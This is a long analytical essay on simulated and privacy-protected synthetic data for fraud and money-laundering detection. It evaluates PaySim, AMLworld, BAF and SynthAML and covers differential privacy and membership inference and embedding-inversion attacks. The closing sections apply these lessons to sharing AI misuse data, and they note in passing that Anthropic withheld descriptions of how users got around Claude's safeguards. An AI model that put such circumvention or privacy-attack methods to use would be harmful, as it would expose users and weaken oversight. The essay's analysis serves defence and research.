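The main advantage of simulated data is that the labels are complete. Real records identify only the crimes that somebody noticed, and most laundering goes undetected. Suppose 100 payments in a bank's files are laundering, but investigators have found only 30 of them. A new detector flags 60 of the 100, including 20 that investigators had found, and no legitimate payments. Only those 20 would count as correct under the bank's labels, whereas all 60 would count under complete labels like a simulator's. Altman and colleagues argue that this makes simulated data better than real data for comparing detectors.

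However, the labels are complete only for crimes the simulator's author thought of, so the test may be circular. The author writes rules for how criminals behave, and a detector that learns those rules scores well whether or not real criminals follow them.

A high score on simulated data can mean little, as the early version of PaySim shows. Lopez-Rojas and Axelsson simulated a network of launderers and trained several detectors on the output. The most accurate detector found 5,954 of the 6,006 suspicious transactions and raised only 14 false alarms among about 481,000 honest ones. But the researchers had no real transactions from the service, so they couldn't check whether its launderers would behave like the simulated ones.

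Visbeek and colleagues came close to recovering PaySim's rules. Their system searches for a short formula that separates fraud from honest payments. Its best formula amounts to flagging a payment as fraud when it is a transfer, the recipient's recorded balance is zero both before and after, and the amount is close to or above the largest of the recipient's last seven payments. This rule had an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.82 for a far more complex detector.

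A fraud expert at a large Dutch bank found the rule sensible. Visbeek and colleagues take the zero balances to mean that the recipient uses another bank, from which stolen money is harder to recover. But the expert may have been explaining an accident of record-keeping. If the service cancels fraudulent transfers, as PaySim's developers suggest, then a canceled transfer to an empty account would also leave a balance of zero before and after.

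The crimes a simulator's author chooses to include can also determine which detector looks best. Sharma gave a detector extra columns describing each account's connections, and its average precision on PaySim fell slightly, from 0.768 to 0.761. Sharma then added 40 fraud rings, each with five accounts and six fraudulent transfers. With the extra columns, the detector caught all 39 ring transactions in the test data, compared with 30 without them. The test was fairly easy, because transactions from the same ring could appear in both the training and test data. Still, a researcher with only the original file might have concluded that the extra columns didn't help.

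This objection applies less to AMLworld, because much of its laundering follows no set pattern and its detectors are far from perfect. But a simulation can be difficult without being realistic. The decision trees also had an advantage because their extra columns counted cycles and scatter-gather patterns, two of the eight patterns that the simulator generates.

Altman and colleagues also tested whether detectors trained on the HI datasets worked on the LI ones. A graph neural network trained on HI-Medium scored 0.37 on LI-Medium, better than any detector trained on LI-Medium itself. The same type trained on HI-Small scored zero on LI-Small. A little further training on LI-Small raised this to 0.27. If a detector can fail completely when the same simulator's settings change, its score is weak evidence of how it would perform at a bank.

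Simulators are safest for questions that don't depend on how criminals behave, such as whether a method runs fast enough or works when fraud is very rare. *Explainable and Adaptive Machine Learning for Fraud Risk Detection in Bangladesh's Digital* (2026) uses PaySim in roughly this way, as a stand-in for the transaction types and rarity of fraud in Bangladeshi mobile payments, but not as evidence of how fraudsters there behave.

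*Analysis of fraud controls using the PaySim financial simulator* (2018) goes further, concluding that simulated data can be as good as the original for choosing the thresholds at which a service flags a payment. This use is riskier because the best threshold depends on how much thieves try to take at once, and PaySim's fraudsters are invented.

Adding more types of crime to a simulator helps a little. The version of PaySim by voutilad includes fraudsters who open accounts under false identities and others who steal from customers through compromised merchants, but both types still reflect one programmer's idea of a fraudster. A better remedy is a transfer test, which checks whether results on simulated data hold on real data. Allen, like Altman and colleagues, tested detectors only on simulated payments. Jensen and colleagues took another approach for their SynthAML dataset, learning the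 patterns of crime from confidential records instead of writing them by hand.

### Whether published patterns help launderers

Simulated data contains no real customers, but it describes crimes and so could help criminals. In their paper's ethics section, Altman and colleagues argue that launderers already have the advantage, because most laundering goes undetected, and that better data will mainly help the people trying to catch them. They do think, like Bolton and Hand, that publishing a bank's detection methods would help criminals.

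AMLworld's data was released without its code because a launderer with the code could adjust a scheme, generate the transactions and run them through any detector they could get hold of, repeating this until the scheme went undetected. This is much harder with a fixed set of transactions.

The argument is convincing for the eight patterns themselves. Splitting money among several accounts and collecting it again is a well-known method, and American launderers were splitting deposits by the 1970s. The patterns also leave out the hard parts of the crime, such as how to open the accounts and which payments a given bank will question. AMLSim's code, which generates the same patterns, is already public.

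Altman and colleagues published the code for their graph neural networks, which detect money laundering, so a launderer could train one on the public AMLworld data and practice evading it. For now, this would reveal little about any real bank's detector. But Altman and colleagues also suggest that banks could train their detectors on AMLworld data before refining them on their own records. If many banks did, the launderer's detector would reveal more about the ones banks use.

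Withholding the code also hinders honest researchers. They can best find out whether a detector has merely learned the simulator's rules by reading those rules, changing them and retesting the detector. Anyone can do this with CardSim, whose code is public, but outsiders can't do it with AMLworld.

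## Fitting a generator to confidential bank records

A simulator's author has to invent the criminals' behavior. A bank with real cases can instead train a statistical model on its confidential records and publish rows sampled from the model. Such a fitted generator can learn signs of fraud that nobody thought to write down, but it can also learn details of particular customers and repeat them in its output. The Bank Account Fraud (BAF) suite and SynthAML are two public datasets made this way. Differential privacy, a leading standard for protecting people in released data, is one way to judge how well each dataset protects customers.

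### Differential privacy in a single count

Suppose a bank wants to publish the number of fraudulent applications from a small town, and the true count is 12. Someone who knows that exactly 11 of the applicants other than Ann were fraudsters could work out that Ann was the twelfth. The bank can prevent this by adding random noise to the count.

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the release. Take two files, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record, and let S be any set of possible releases. A random procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds whichever of the files is called D:

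P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. When it is small, the release would look much the same with or without the record. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails, and it is zero in this example.

Ann's record can change the count by at most 1. The bank can therefore add Laplace noise, which is most likely to be near zero and becomes e^ε times less likely with each unit away from it. Its scale, which is also its average size, is 1/ε. If ε is 1, a published count of 12.7 is 2.72 times as likely when the true count is 12 as when it is 11. This ratio is the largest possible for any published count. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that Ann was a fraudster could become at most 73% sure that she was.

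| ε | Average error in the count | Most that a 50% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 10 | 0.1 | Over 99.99% |

The budgets for separate releases add up, so if the bank publishes a second count about the same people, also with ε = 1, the total budget is 2 and the suspicion could rise to 88%. But calculations on the published numbers use up no more of the budget, as long as nobody goes back to the confidential file. This is called the post-processing property. It lets analysts use a differentially private synthetic table for many different tasks without further loss of privacy, as *Minimax optimal differentially private synthetic data for smooth queries* (2026) explains.

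*Measuring Privacy Risks and Tradeoffs in Financial Synthetic Data Generation* (Zuo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses the common version of differential privacy, which protects one record at a time. In a file of payments, this protection may be much weaker for a person than for a single payment. If a customer has 100 payments and each is a separate record, the privacy budget for that customer can be as high as 100ε.

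### How the BAF suite was made

Jesus and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud detection company Feedzai, based BAF on online applications for accounts at a large bank. Fraudsters apply under stolen or invented identities, then run up the credit line or use the account to receive illicit payments. The records cover eight months, and between 0.85% and 1.5% of each month's applications were fraudulent.

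The team first reduced the number of features, which made the generator easier to train and left less information that could be used to trace an applicant. They trained 200 fraud detectors with LightGBM, a program that builds each detector from many decision trees, and listed the thirty most important features for each of the best five. The five lists contained 43 different features, and the team chose thirty of these by hand, preferring those that were easy to interpret and not redundant.

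They then added Laplace noise to each column and grouped ages and incomes into bands. To choose the amount of noise, they measured the share of frauds a detector caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of honest applicants. They settled on a level that lowered the share of frauds caught by about five percentage points, to 70%.

Next, the team trained a CTGAN, a generator made of two neural networks. One turns random numbers into artificial rows, and the other learns to distinguish those rows from the training rows. Each improves in response to the other. CTGAN has no built-in way to represent time, so the team added a column for the month. They trained 70 CTGANs with different settings, and 20 of them failed to reproduce the monthly pattern of applications and fraud.

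The chosen generator produced 2.5 million rows, which the team reduced to one million by matching the original's monthly volumes and fraud rates. They also excluded any row that exactly matched a real application or another published row. The suite contains a base version and five variants for studying fairness, each with a million rows. In one variant, half the applicants belong to an age group with a fraud rate of 1.9% and half to one with a rate of 0.4%. On the base version, the best detectors wrongly flagged older applicants more than three times as often as younger ones.

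Jesus and colleagues tested how well detectors trained on real applications worked on generated ones, and vice versa. The table shows the share of frauds the detectors caught when they wrongly flagged 5% of honest applicants.

| Training data | Test data | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 75.4% |
| Generated | Real | 62.7% |
| Generated | Generated | 56.0% |
| Real | Generated | 37.2% |

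A detector trained on generated applications is still quite useful on real ones. The result in the last row is more worrying: a detector trained on real fraud missed most of the generated fraud. The generator seems to have lost some of the real warning signs and added patterns that real fraud doesn't have. A researcher who uses only BAF may therefore be giving detectors higher scores for finding those added patterns.

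### Why the team did not use a privacy-trained generator

A developer can also build differential privacy into the generator's training. Jesus and colleagues decided against this because the available methods produced data with poor utility. More recent results suggest that poor utility is still a problem.

Zuo and colleagues built a private version of CTGAN, which uses a generator to produce rows and a discriminator to score them. Only the discriminator is trained on real records, so they limit how much each record can change it and add noise to every change. The generator learns only from the discriminator's scores, so the post-processing property covers everything it produces. The researchers also fixed leaks that remained in earlier private versions. For example, ordinary CTGAN divides numerical columns into bins based on the real data, and those bins reveal something about the data.

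They trained detectors on the generated data and tested them on real data from six datasets, on subjects such as loan defaults and customers leaving a bank. Their measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of positive and negative cases that a detector classifies correctly. Guessing scores 50%. Averaged over the six datasets, the results were:

| Training data | Average balanced accuracy |
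|---|---|
| Real records | 68% |
| Ordinary CTGAN | 62% |
| Private CTGAN, ε = 10 | 60% |
| Private CTGAN, ε = 5 | 60% |
| Private CTGAN, ε = 1 | 55% |

Fraud would probably be harder to reproduce because it is rarer. The rarest class in these datasets made up 6.7% of records, while fraud makes up about 1% of BAF. Differential privacy limits the influence of each record, which makes a pattern found in only a few records hard to learn. A private version of another generator, TVAE, often produced almost no records of the rarer class.

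### What BAF's noise and copy filter guarantee

The noise in BAF provides an extremely weak differential privacy guarantee. Jesus and colleagues describe the privacy budget as the inverse of the noise scale, and they chose a scale of 0.0001, which makes the budget 10,000 for each column. The budgets for thirty columns could add up to 300,000. Even for one column, the limit e^ε has more than 4,000 digits, so it has no practical effect.

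The formula assumes that each column has a range of 1. In such a column, noise of this scale would typically change a value of 0.6200 to something between 0.6199 and 0.6201. The loss of five percentage points in the team's trial shows that the noise affected the detectors, but a loss of accuracy does not measure privacy. Most of BAF's protection must come from the age and income bands, the smaller number of features and the generator's failure to memorize applicants, none of which comes with a guarantee.

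Removing exact copies adds little protection, because a generated row that differed from a real application only in the month would pass the filter. An exact match also doesn't prove that a generator copied anyone, since two people can have the same values by chance. *CoRTeC* (2026), which presents a differentially private method for releasing tables, found no copies of training rows in its synthetic versions of a census dataset, while 0.11% of the real rows set aside for testing were exact duplicates.

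A filter can even leak information, because it consults the real records after the generator has finished. This breaks the post-processing property, so a guarantee for the generator would no longer cover the published file. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) demonstrated this in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, using records of only two values each. They sampled 100,000 synthetic datasets, removed every point identical or very close to a real one, and plotted the rest. The unusual real records showed up as holes, a pattern they called "Swiss cheese". This attack fails on data with many columns unless the attacker is looking for particular records, so BAF's filter probably reveals very little about its applicants.

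### Testing whether a person's record was used

Researchers can test a synthetic table's privacy by attacking it. In a membership inference attack, the attacker has a person's record and tries to work out whether it was in the generator's training data. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) divides recent attacks into three types. Distance-based attacks check how close the record is to the nearest synthetic row, and density-based attacks check whether synthetic rows are unusually crowded around it. Shadow-model attacks give more reliable predictions but need far more computation, because the attacker trains many generators to see what difference the record makes.

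Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, used shadow models to check the privacy tests that companies often rely on. A synthetic table passes these tests if it has no more exact copies of the training rows, and no more very close matches, than a separate set of real records does. The researchers tried three generators, including CTGAN, on three datasets. For each record they attacked, they trained 1,000 generators, half with the record and half without, and taught a classifier to tell the two groups' tables apart. In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic table passed the tests. The attacks still worked on many records, with an AUC above 0.8 for some.

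Most of these attacks targeted the 100 records that looked most exposed. For one combination, the researchers attacked all 1,000 records in the training data. The AUC was at least 0.8 for 54 of them and at least 0.6 for 200.

The most exposed record belonged to the only person in a census dataset whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". The country appeared in 92% of the synthetic tables when CTGAN's training data included this person, and in none otherwise. Anyone who saw it in a table could therefore conclude that the person had been in the training data, even though no synthetic row was a copy of their record or especially close to it. BAF was also made with a CTGAN and a check for exact copies, which would miss this kind of leak. The age and income bands make such a leak less likely, as would a bank file much larger than 1,000 records.

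Jesus and colleagues kept their generator private, which makes attacks harder but not impossible. The attack in *MIA-EPT* (2025) uses the published synthetic table and doesn't need access to the generator. The attacker must know which type of generator produced the table, but the BAF paper gives both the type and the range of settings tested. The attacker would also need similar real data to train shadow models, which few outsiders other than banks would have.

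Releasing a fixed file and keeping the generator private also prevents attacks that use the generator repeatedly. Some companies let customers generate new tables and see how each one scores on the standard privacy tests. Ganev and De Cristofaro studied this arrangement and, by altering rows and watching the scores, reconstructed between 78% and 100% of the unusual records in the training data.

Zuo and colleagues' attacks on financial data succeeded between 41% and 55% of the time, where guessing would succeed 50% of the time. They did no better against generators with no formal privacy protection, so the researchers conclude that a low success rate can't be taken as evidence of protection. Their attack was also lighter than Yao and colleagues', with ten pairs of shadow models for each test instead of 1,000 models for each record.

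### The Gaussian copula behind SynthAML

SynthAML is a synthetic dataset based on alerts about possible money laundering at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. Jensen and colleagues, some of whom worked at the bank, started with 20,000 real alerts from 2020 and 2021 and up to a year of transactions before each one. Bank officers had dismissed some of the alerts and reported the others to the authorities. The synthetic dataset also has 20,000 alerts, with more than 16 million transactions.

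The generator is a Gaussian copula, which models the spread of values in each column separately from the relationships between columns. For each column, the software picks the standard distribution that fits best. It converts every value to a percentile of that distribution, then to the matching point on a normal distribution. A payment at the 97.7th percentile becomes 2, because 97.7% of a normal distribution lies below the point two standard deviations above the average. The software then measures how the converted columns vary together.

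To create a row, the software draws random numbers with the same correlations and reverses the conversion. Suppose the number of a client's cash deposits and their average size have a correlation of 0.6 on the normal scale. If the software draws 2 for the number of deposits, it draws the average size from a bell curve centered on 1.2, the 88th percentile.

SynthAML needs an extra step because each alert has many transactions. The software fits a small copula to the transactions behind each alert and adds the fitted parameters to the alert's row. It then fits another copula to the extended table of alerts. To generate data, it draws an alert from this second copula and uses the parameters in that row to draw the alert's transactions.

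The method loses some details that matter to an investigator. Real customers often move round sums, such as 100 or 500 kroner, which appear as spikes in the bank's data, but most of these spikes are missing from SynthAML. A copula captures relationships between pairs of columns but not more complicated combinations. For example, if cash deposits were suspicious only in accounts that also sent money abroad, it would reproduce that pattern poorly.

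Being in the training data is more sensitive for SynthAML than for BAF, because it means that the bank suspected someone of laundering money rather than that they applied for an account. Jensen and colleagues added noise to the dates, times and amounts, but they give no privacy budget. The risk is also hard to estimate, because attacks on synthetic data with linked tables "remain relatively underexplored", according to *Finding Connections* (2026).

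### Why Spar Nord withheld its code

Spar Nord released neither the real alerts nor the code that prepared them for the generator and processed its output. According to Jensen and colleagues, the bank felt the code would reveal sensitive information about its internal setup and the real data. Their paper describes these steps but leaves out several of the numbers.

According to the published steps, the team generated the transactions, then adjusted their averages and spreads to roughly match the real ones for each type of transaction and alert outcome. They then rescaled all the amounts to hide the original units. Someone who had the code and its settings might be able to reverse the scaling and learn the typical size of a payment in a case the bank had reported. Principal component masking similarly uses secret weights to hide the original values.

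To conceal other facts about the bank, the team changed the proportions of male and high-risk clients before fitting the generator, moved each synthetic alert to a random date in the same quarter, and added noise to the charts of real data in their paper. About 17% of the synthetic alerts are reported ones, but the bank's true share may differ.

Differential privacy would not have protected these facts. It hides the effect of any one record while keeping totals and averages as accurate as possible, and here the totals and averages were confidential. *Six Levels of Privacy* (2024) uses the term "property inference" for recovering such facts from synthetic data, and notes that preventing it necessarily makes the data less faithful to the original.

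Jensen and colleagues also considered whether launderers could learn from SynthAML. They argue that copying its transactions would be unwise, because every one comes from behavior that raised an alert, and that avoiding its patterns wouldn't be safe either, because the data covers only some of the bank's rules. But the first argument leaves out the dismissed alerts, which show behavior that an officer examined and accepted. A launderer would still learn little from them, because each transaction has only a time, a direction, a type and a rescaled amount.

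### Whether results on SynthAML transfer to real alerts

Jensen and colleagues used real records to run a transfer test. They summarized the transactions behind each alert in 56 features, such as the average size of incoming cash payments. They then trained six types of model to predict whether the bank had reported an alert, using alerts from 2020 for training and alerts from 2021 for testing. They ran each type ten times with default settings. The table gives the average AUC as a percentage.

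| Model | Trained and tested on synthetic alerts | Trained on synthetic, tested on real | Trained and tested on real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 64.10 | 64.48 | 74.75 |
| LightGBM | 63.69 | 63.09 | 75.55 |
| Random forest | 62.62 | 58.87 | 74.99 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 57.27 | 58.40 | 66.50 |
| Support vector machine | 56.30 | 54.85 | 67.55 |
| Decision tree | 52.00 | 52.26 | 56.35 |

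Jensen and colleagues conclude that performance on SynthAML can transfer to the real world. The first two columns of scores support this in one sense. If a model is trained on synthetic alerts, its score on other synthetic alerts is a good guide to its score on real ones. For five of the six models, the two scores differed by less than 1.5 points, and all six models ranked in the same order on both kinds of alerts.

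However, synthetic alerts are a poor substitute for real ones in training. LightGBM scored 75.55 when trained on real alerts and 63.09 when trained on synthetic ones. Guessing would score 50, so training on synthetic alerts cut the model's advantage over guessing by about half when telling reported alerts from dismissed ones.

Most researchers would use SynthAML to decide which method is best, and a bank would then train that method on its own records. The first and last columns of scores are therefore the ones to compare. Logistic regression scores highest on synthetic alerts but comes third on real ones, behind LightGBM and random forest. The perceptron and the support vector machine also swap ranks.

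The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Six models are too few to make this convincing, since a random order would match at least this well about one time in twenty. The agreement also depends partly on the decision tree, which comes last in both columns. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.6.

A bank that chose logistic regression because of SynthAML would lose little, since it scored only 0.8 points below the best model on real alerts. A researcher could be misled more seriously by concluding that complex models have no advantage over a simple one. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, while LightGBM and random forest can also learn from combinations of features. The copula probably removed many of the combinations that help those two models on real alerts. Zuo and colleagues' results fit this explanation.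 Their Gaussian copula reproduced individual columns well, but detectors trained on its output had an average balanced accuracy of only 52%, the lowest of the four ordinary generators.

The test may also make the synthetic data look better than it is, because the generator learned from all the real alerts, including the 2021 alerts later used for testing. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge this, but say they aimed to check whether performance transfers, not to predict outcomes as well as possible. Fitting the generator to the 2020 alerts alone would make the test stricter.

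Even then, the test would cover only one bank and only clients who had already raised an alert. The label records an officer's decision to report, not proof of laundering. Researchers already treat SynthAML as a benchmark for newer tools. For example, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, describe it as suitable for evaluating language models that sort alerts. But the transfer test included no language models, so it gives no direct evidence that their ranking on SynthAML would hold at a bank.

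### Private generators with hand-written crimes

Some recent projects combine a simulator with formal privacy guarantees. *Differentially private synthetic data generation for mobile money fraud detection* (Azamuke, 2025) describes a simulator of clients, merchants and banks, calibrated with totals from real mobile money transactions. A second version, MoMTSimDP, adds noise to guarantee differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. In a simulation of 100,000 clients, the noise raised the total error against the real data only slightly, from 2.0010 to 2.0070.

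Privacy did much less damage here than it did in training CTGAN, probably because one person has little effect on a total taken over many customers. The simulator needs only such totals, while CTGAN has to learn the details of individual rows. But the small error is mainly evidence that the noise did little extra damage to the simulation, and weaker evidence that the simulated fraud is realistic. Azamuke tested four types of detector and reports that two of them, random forest and XGBoost, kept an AUC of at least 0.79 under differential privacy.

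The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has tried a similar combination for money laundering. *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering Project Report* (Gosland, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset based on anonymized records from banks. The team used AIM, a differentially private generator, and experts wrote the laundering typologies, such as moving money in a circle or keeping payments below a reporting threshold.

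AIM generates each transaction independently, so it is poor at reproducing crimes that unfold over several payments. The team therefore chose accounts from the generated data and built the typologies around them. This restores the sequences but also the circularity of simulators such as AMLSim. The report warns that firms could tune their systems to the embedded typologies without getting better at detecting other crimes.

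Other generators have the same difficulty with sequences, and an ordinary transfer test can miss it. *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* compared four generators on signs of fraud such as bursts of payments and groups of accounts sharing a device. It measured the gap between real and synthetic data as a multiple of the gap between two random halves of the real data. On the IEEE-CIS payments, the gaps in timing and bursts were 24 to 39 times as large. CTGAN preserved shared devices worst but had the second-best transfer score, with an AUC of 0.798 compared with 0.903 for real training data. A bank that used CTGAN's output to set a limit on payments per hour could get the limit badly wrong despite that score.

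Gosland and colleagues report that the FCA's dataset closely matched the statistics of the source records and that its typologies ranged from easy to hard to detect. They describe the privacy protection as strong but do not state the privacy budget, ε, so a reader can't tell whether it was closer to 1 or 10,000. As further protection, the FCA limited the data to firms taking part in a supervised trial, under contract and strict controls.

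## Why hiding people is not the same as hiding dangerous methods

An AI developer holds records much like a bank's, and the two fields match up fairly well.

| Fraud detection | AI misuse evaluation | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | AI developer | Customers report stolen money to the bank, but the developer may never hear about a successful misuse |
| Customer's payment record | User's conversation | A payment record exposes the customer, while a conversation can also teach its reader how to do harm |
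| Typology, such as passing money round a cycle of accounts | Threat description, such as the stages of a cyberattack | Launderers already know most typologies, while a detailed threat description may be new to an attacker |
| Fraud detector | Misuse classifier | A detector can work on masked numbers, while a classifier usually needs readable text |

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose controls on new pathogen data that could give AI models dangerous abilities, and write that they "draw inspiration from the literature on securing private data". But they don't expect privacy checks to catch biological hazards. For the most sensitive data, they recommend trusted research environments, which are secure systems where approved users run code on data they cannot take away. Staff would check anything leaving the system for personal information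 and, separately, for dangerous sequences or protocols.

Most payment records don't need the second check, because a row showing £40 spent at a bakery teaches a thief very little.

### What differential privacy leaves visible

*The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) explains the limits of the guarantee with a story about a smoker called Mary. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. They would have risen whether or not she took part, so the harm came from the finding rather than her participation. Differential privacy protects Mary only from harm caused by her own record. It deliberately preserves the finding, which is the purpose of the study.

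With misuse data, the finding itself may be the dangerous part. Suppose a developer has 1,000 transcripts of people seeking help with something harmful, and 400 of them include the same step. The developer publishes a count for that step, adding Laplace noise with a privacy budget of 1. The published count will be between 397 and 403 about 95% of the time. The privacy guarantee still limits what a reader can learn about any one user, but the reader now knows the step and roughly how common it is.

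More noise wouldn't help much. To hide a count of 400, the developer would need noise with an average size of about 400, which means a privacy budget of 0.0025. That much noise would make the smaller counts in the same table useless, and the step's name would still appear.

Now suppose another step appears in only one transcript. Listing it at all would reveal that somebody in the data had used it, so a private release normally drops any step whose noisy count falls below a threshold. If each transcript counts towards only one step, a suitable threshold is:

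threshold = 1 + ln(1/(2δ)) / ε

With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the threshold is 14.1. The common step passes easily, while the rare one has a one-in-a-million chance of passing.

Yet the rare step could be more dangerous. Four hundred people may share a step because it is widely available online, while the single transcript may come from a specialist who has found something new. An evaluator would especially want to test the new step. Bolton and Hand point out that a detector trained on labelled cases can find only types of fraud that have happened before, and a misuse classifier may have a similar weakness.

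Dropping the rare step keeps it from other attackers, but only by luck, because the guarantee covers single transcripts. If the specialist had made 50 attempts in separate conversations, the count would be about 50 and the step would appear.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loss of rare categories in private summaries of chat logs. Its system uses a language model to suggest categories that the private count may have missed. This can restore a rare category that the model learned in training, but probably not a method that nobody has described before.

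### Anthropic's removal of common methods

Anthropic had the opposite problem, because some methods were common enough to pass its privacy thresholds. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside teams each studied about 250,000 conversations. Claude answered the researchers' questions about each conversation, and a program called Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio) sorted similar answers into groups and dropped any group with too few conversations or accounts. The researchers saw only the descriptions and sizes of the remaining groups.

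Anthropic's staff read every description before sharing it. They shared most of those that revealed misuse, but altered or removed those that described how users got around safeguards rather than what they were trying to do. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), these changes affected 1.9% of the groups in Stanford's study, 3.33% in Oxford's and 1.8% in METR's. Staff had to read the descriptions because requiring a minimum number of users per group doesn't filter out methods.

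The privacy protections held up well. Testers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed. They linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy failure, since many unrelated people use the project. It plans to raise the minimum number of users, which would protect less popular tools. But a harmful recipe that thousands of people had pasted into Claude could still pass the higher minimum.

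### Why text is hard to mask

The nearest text equivalent of the masked columns in the ULB-Worldline data is an embedding, a list of numbers that looks just as unreadable. A model calculates the list from a passage so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to turn embeddings back into text. A program guesses the text, calculates the embedding of its guess and compares that with the target embedding. A second model uses the difference to correct the guess, and the process repeats. The attacker must be able to run the embedding model but doesn't need to know how it works.

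The program's first guesses were never exactly right. After 50 rounds of correction, each searching over several candidates, it recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly (a token is a word or part of one). It also recovered 89% of the full names in hospital notes, which were fake names that other researchers had inserted for privacy. It did worse on longer passages, recovering only 8% exactly in a test where they averaged 81 tokens and the embedding model was different.

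The attack also works on newer commercial models. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, with at most five rounds of correction. The attack recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, ignoring capitalization. Training it took about 62 hours on five graphics processors. The health instructions may have been easier because many used stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", so the rate for specialist biology questions could be lower. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes a method that recovers the key meaning of a text without training a separate attack for each embedding model.

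These attacks threaten short test questions more than long protocols. The topic of a question can be a hazard in itself, and an attacker can learn it from a rough reconstruction. In a long protocol, one wrong quantity could make the result useless, though Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the attacks recovered numbers correctly.

Adding a little noise to the embeddings is a partial defense. In one test, Morris and colleagues cut the reconstruction score to 13% of its original level while making searches only about 2% worse. They tested this only against their existing attack, and an attacker who expected the noise might do better.

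Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that trusted research environments store embeddings or other summaries instead of raw genetic sequences where feasible. The results on reversing text embeddings are a good reason to keep genetic embeddings inside the secure system too, although those results don't prove that anyone can reverse a genetic embedding.

Even a mask that nobody could reverse would be useless for most misuse evaluations, because a language model has to read a question to answer it. Changing a pathogen's name to "organism X" doesn't solve the problem. The question can test the model's knowledge of the pathogen only if the remaining text identifies it, and then an expert reader can identify it too. Developers could perhaps share embeddings as training examples for a misuse classifier, but they would all need to use the same embedding model.

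### When harmless pieces add up

Published figures can also reveal private information when combined. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium. A reader can work out that the remaining conversation showed high frustration, even if Anthropic withholds that figure. Dwork warns that "overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy", but a publisher using differential privacy can at least set a total privacy budget and stop releasing answers when it runs out.

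Nobody has a comparable budget for dangerous knowledge. A reviewer who reads a benchmark's questions one at a time may approve them all and miss a pathway that connects them, like the one in the ABC-Bench tasks. The danger may also depend on what is already public. Suppose four of a procedure's five steps are in textbooks and the benchmark covers only the fifth. The reviewer would have to know what the textbooks contain to see the danger, and couldn't know what another laboratory will publish next year.

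The quantity of data can matter too. Bloomfield and colleagues place genetic sequences of viruses in a less restricted tier than experimental data on what the sequences do, because they assume AI models learn more about dangerous traits from the experimental data. They acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses will thrive from sequences alone. If large volumes of sequences proved enough for a model to learn dangerous traits, the tiers would need revising.

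They also suggest limiting how much each user can download and watching for unusual combinations of datasets. These measures would help against one person taking everything from one provider, but not against someone who collected the pieces from several.

### Judging added risk when information is public

A reviewer can judge a hazard by comparing what an attacker could do with and without the release, much like the comparison in differential privacy. Publishing a fact that a student could find in an hour saves an attacker an hour, but publishing one that a specialist would need a month to find among contradictory papers saves much more, even if every paper was public. An answer key can therefore be dangerous, because experts have already chosen the important questions and checked which answers are right.

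Researchers can directly measure how leaving out training data affects an AI model. Bloomfield and colleagues cite experiments on ESM3 and Evo 2, two models trained on biological sequences. ESM3 did worse on tests about viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of the training data. Evo 2's developers had left out viruses that infect humans, and further training on those viruses improved its predictions about them. To measure how much the test material helps people, evaluators could give it to some novices and give others only the internet, then compare their progress on a harmless stand-in task.

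Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict only newly created data, which largely avoids the question of what to do about data already in circulation. They would also lift the restrictions for a pathogen causing a major outbreak, because sharing then has much larger benefits. Evaluators should weigh the risks and benefits of each test question in the same way, since a public fact that adds little risk may also add little to the test.

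### Sharing chat logs without exposing users

The fraud methods are still useful to AI developers, because misuse data also contains real people's conversations. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages to ChatGPT. They removed messages in which users stated their demographics, then asked a language model to infer each user's age, gender and country from the rest. The model was right about some users, so removing names and addresses solves only part of the privacy problem. However, it mistook half the women for men and did not correctly identify the age of anyone 45 or over.

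Privacy can also interfere with detecting misuse. Some business customers want Anthropic to keep no record of their conversations, but stolen accounts are harder to notice without those records. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a compromise in which the records stay in cloud storage the customer controls.

The main public source of conversations is WildChat, whose creators offered free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish the chats. They used software to remove names and email addresses, but other researchers later found sensitive details it had missed, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). A separate filter removed harmful content. The public version of the latest release, WildChat-4.8M, has 3.20 million conversations, and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM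 Assistants* (2026) reports that its creators removed 1.54 million toxic ones. The removed conversations probably include some that misuse researchers would most like to see. A toxicity filter may also miss a polite request for something dangerous.

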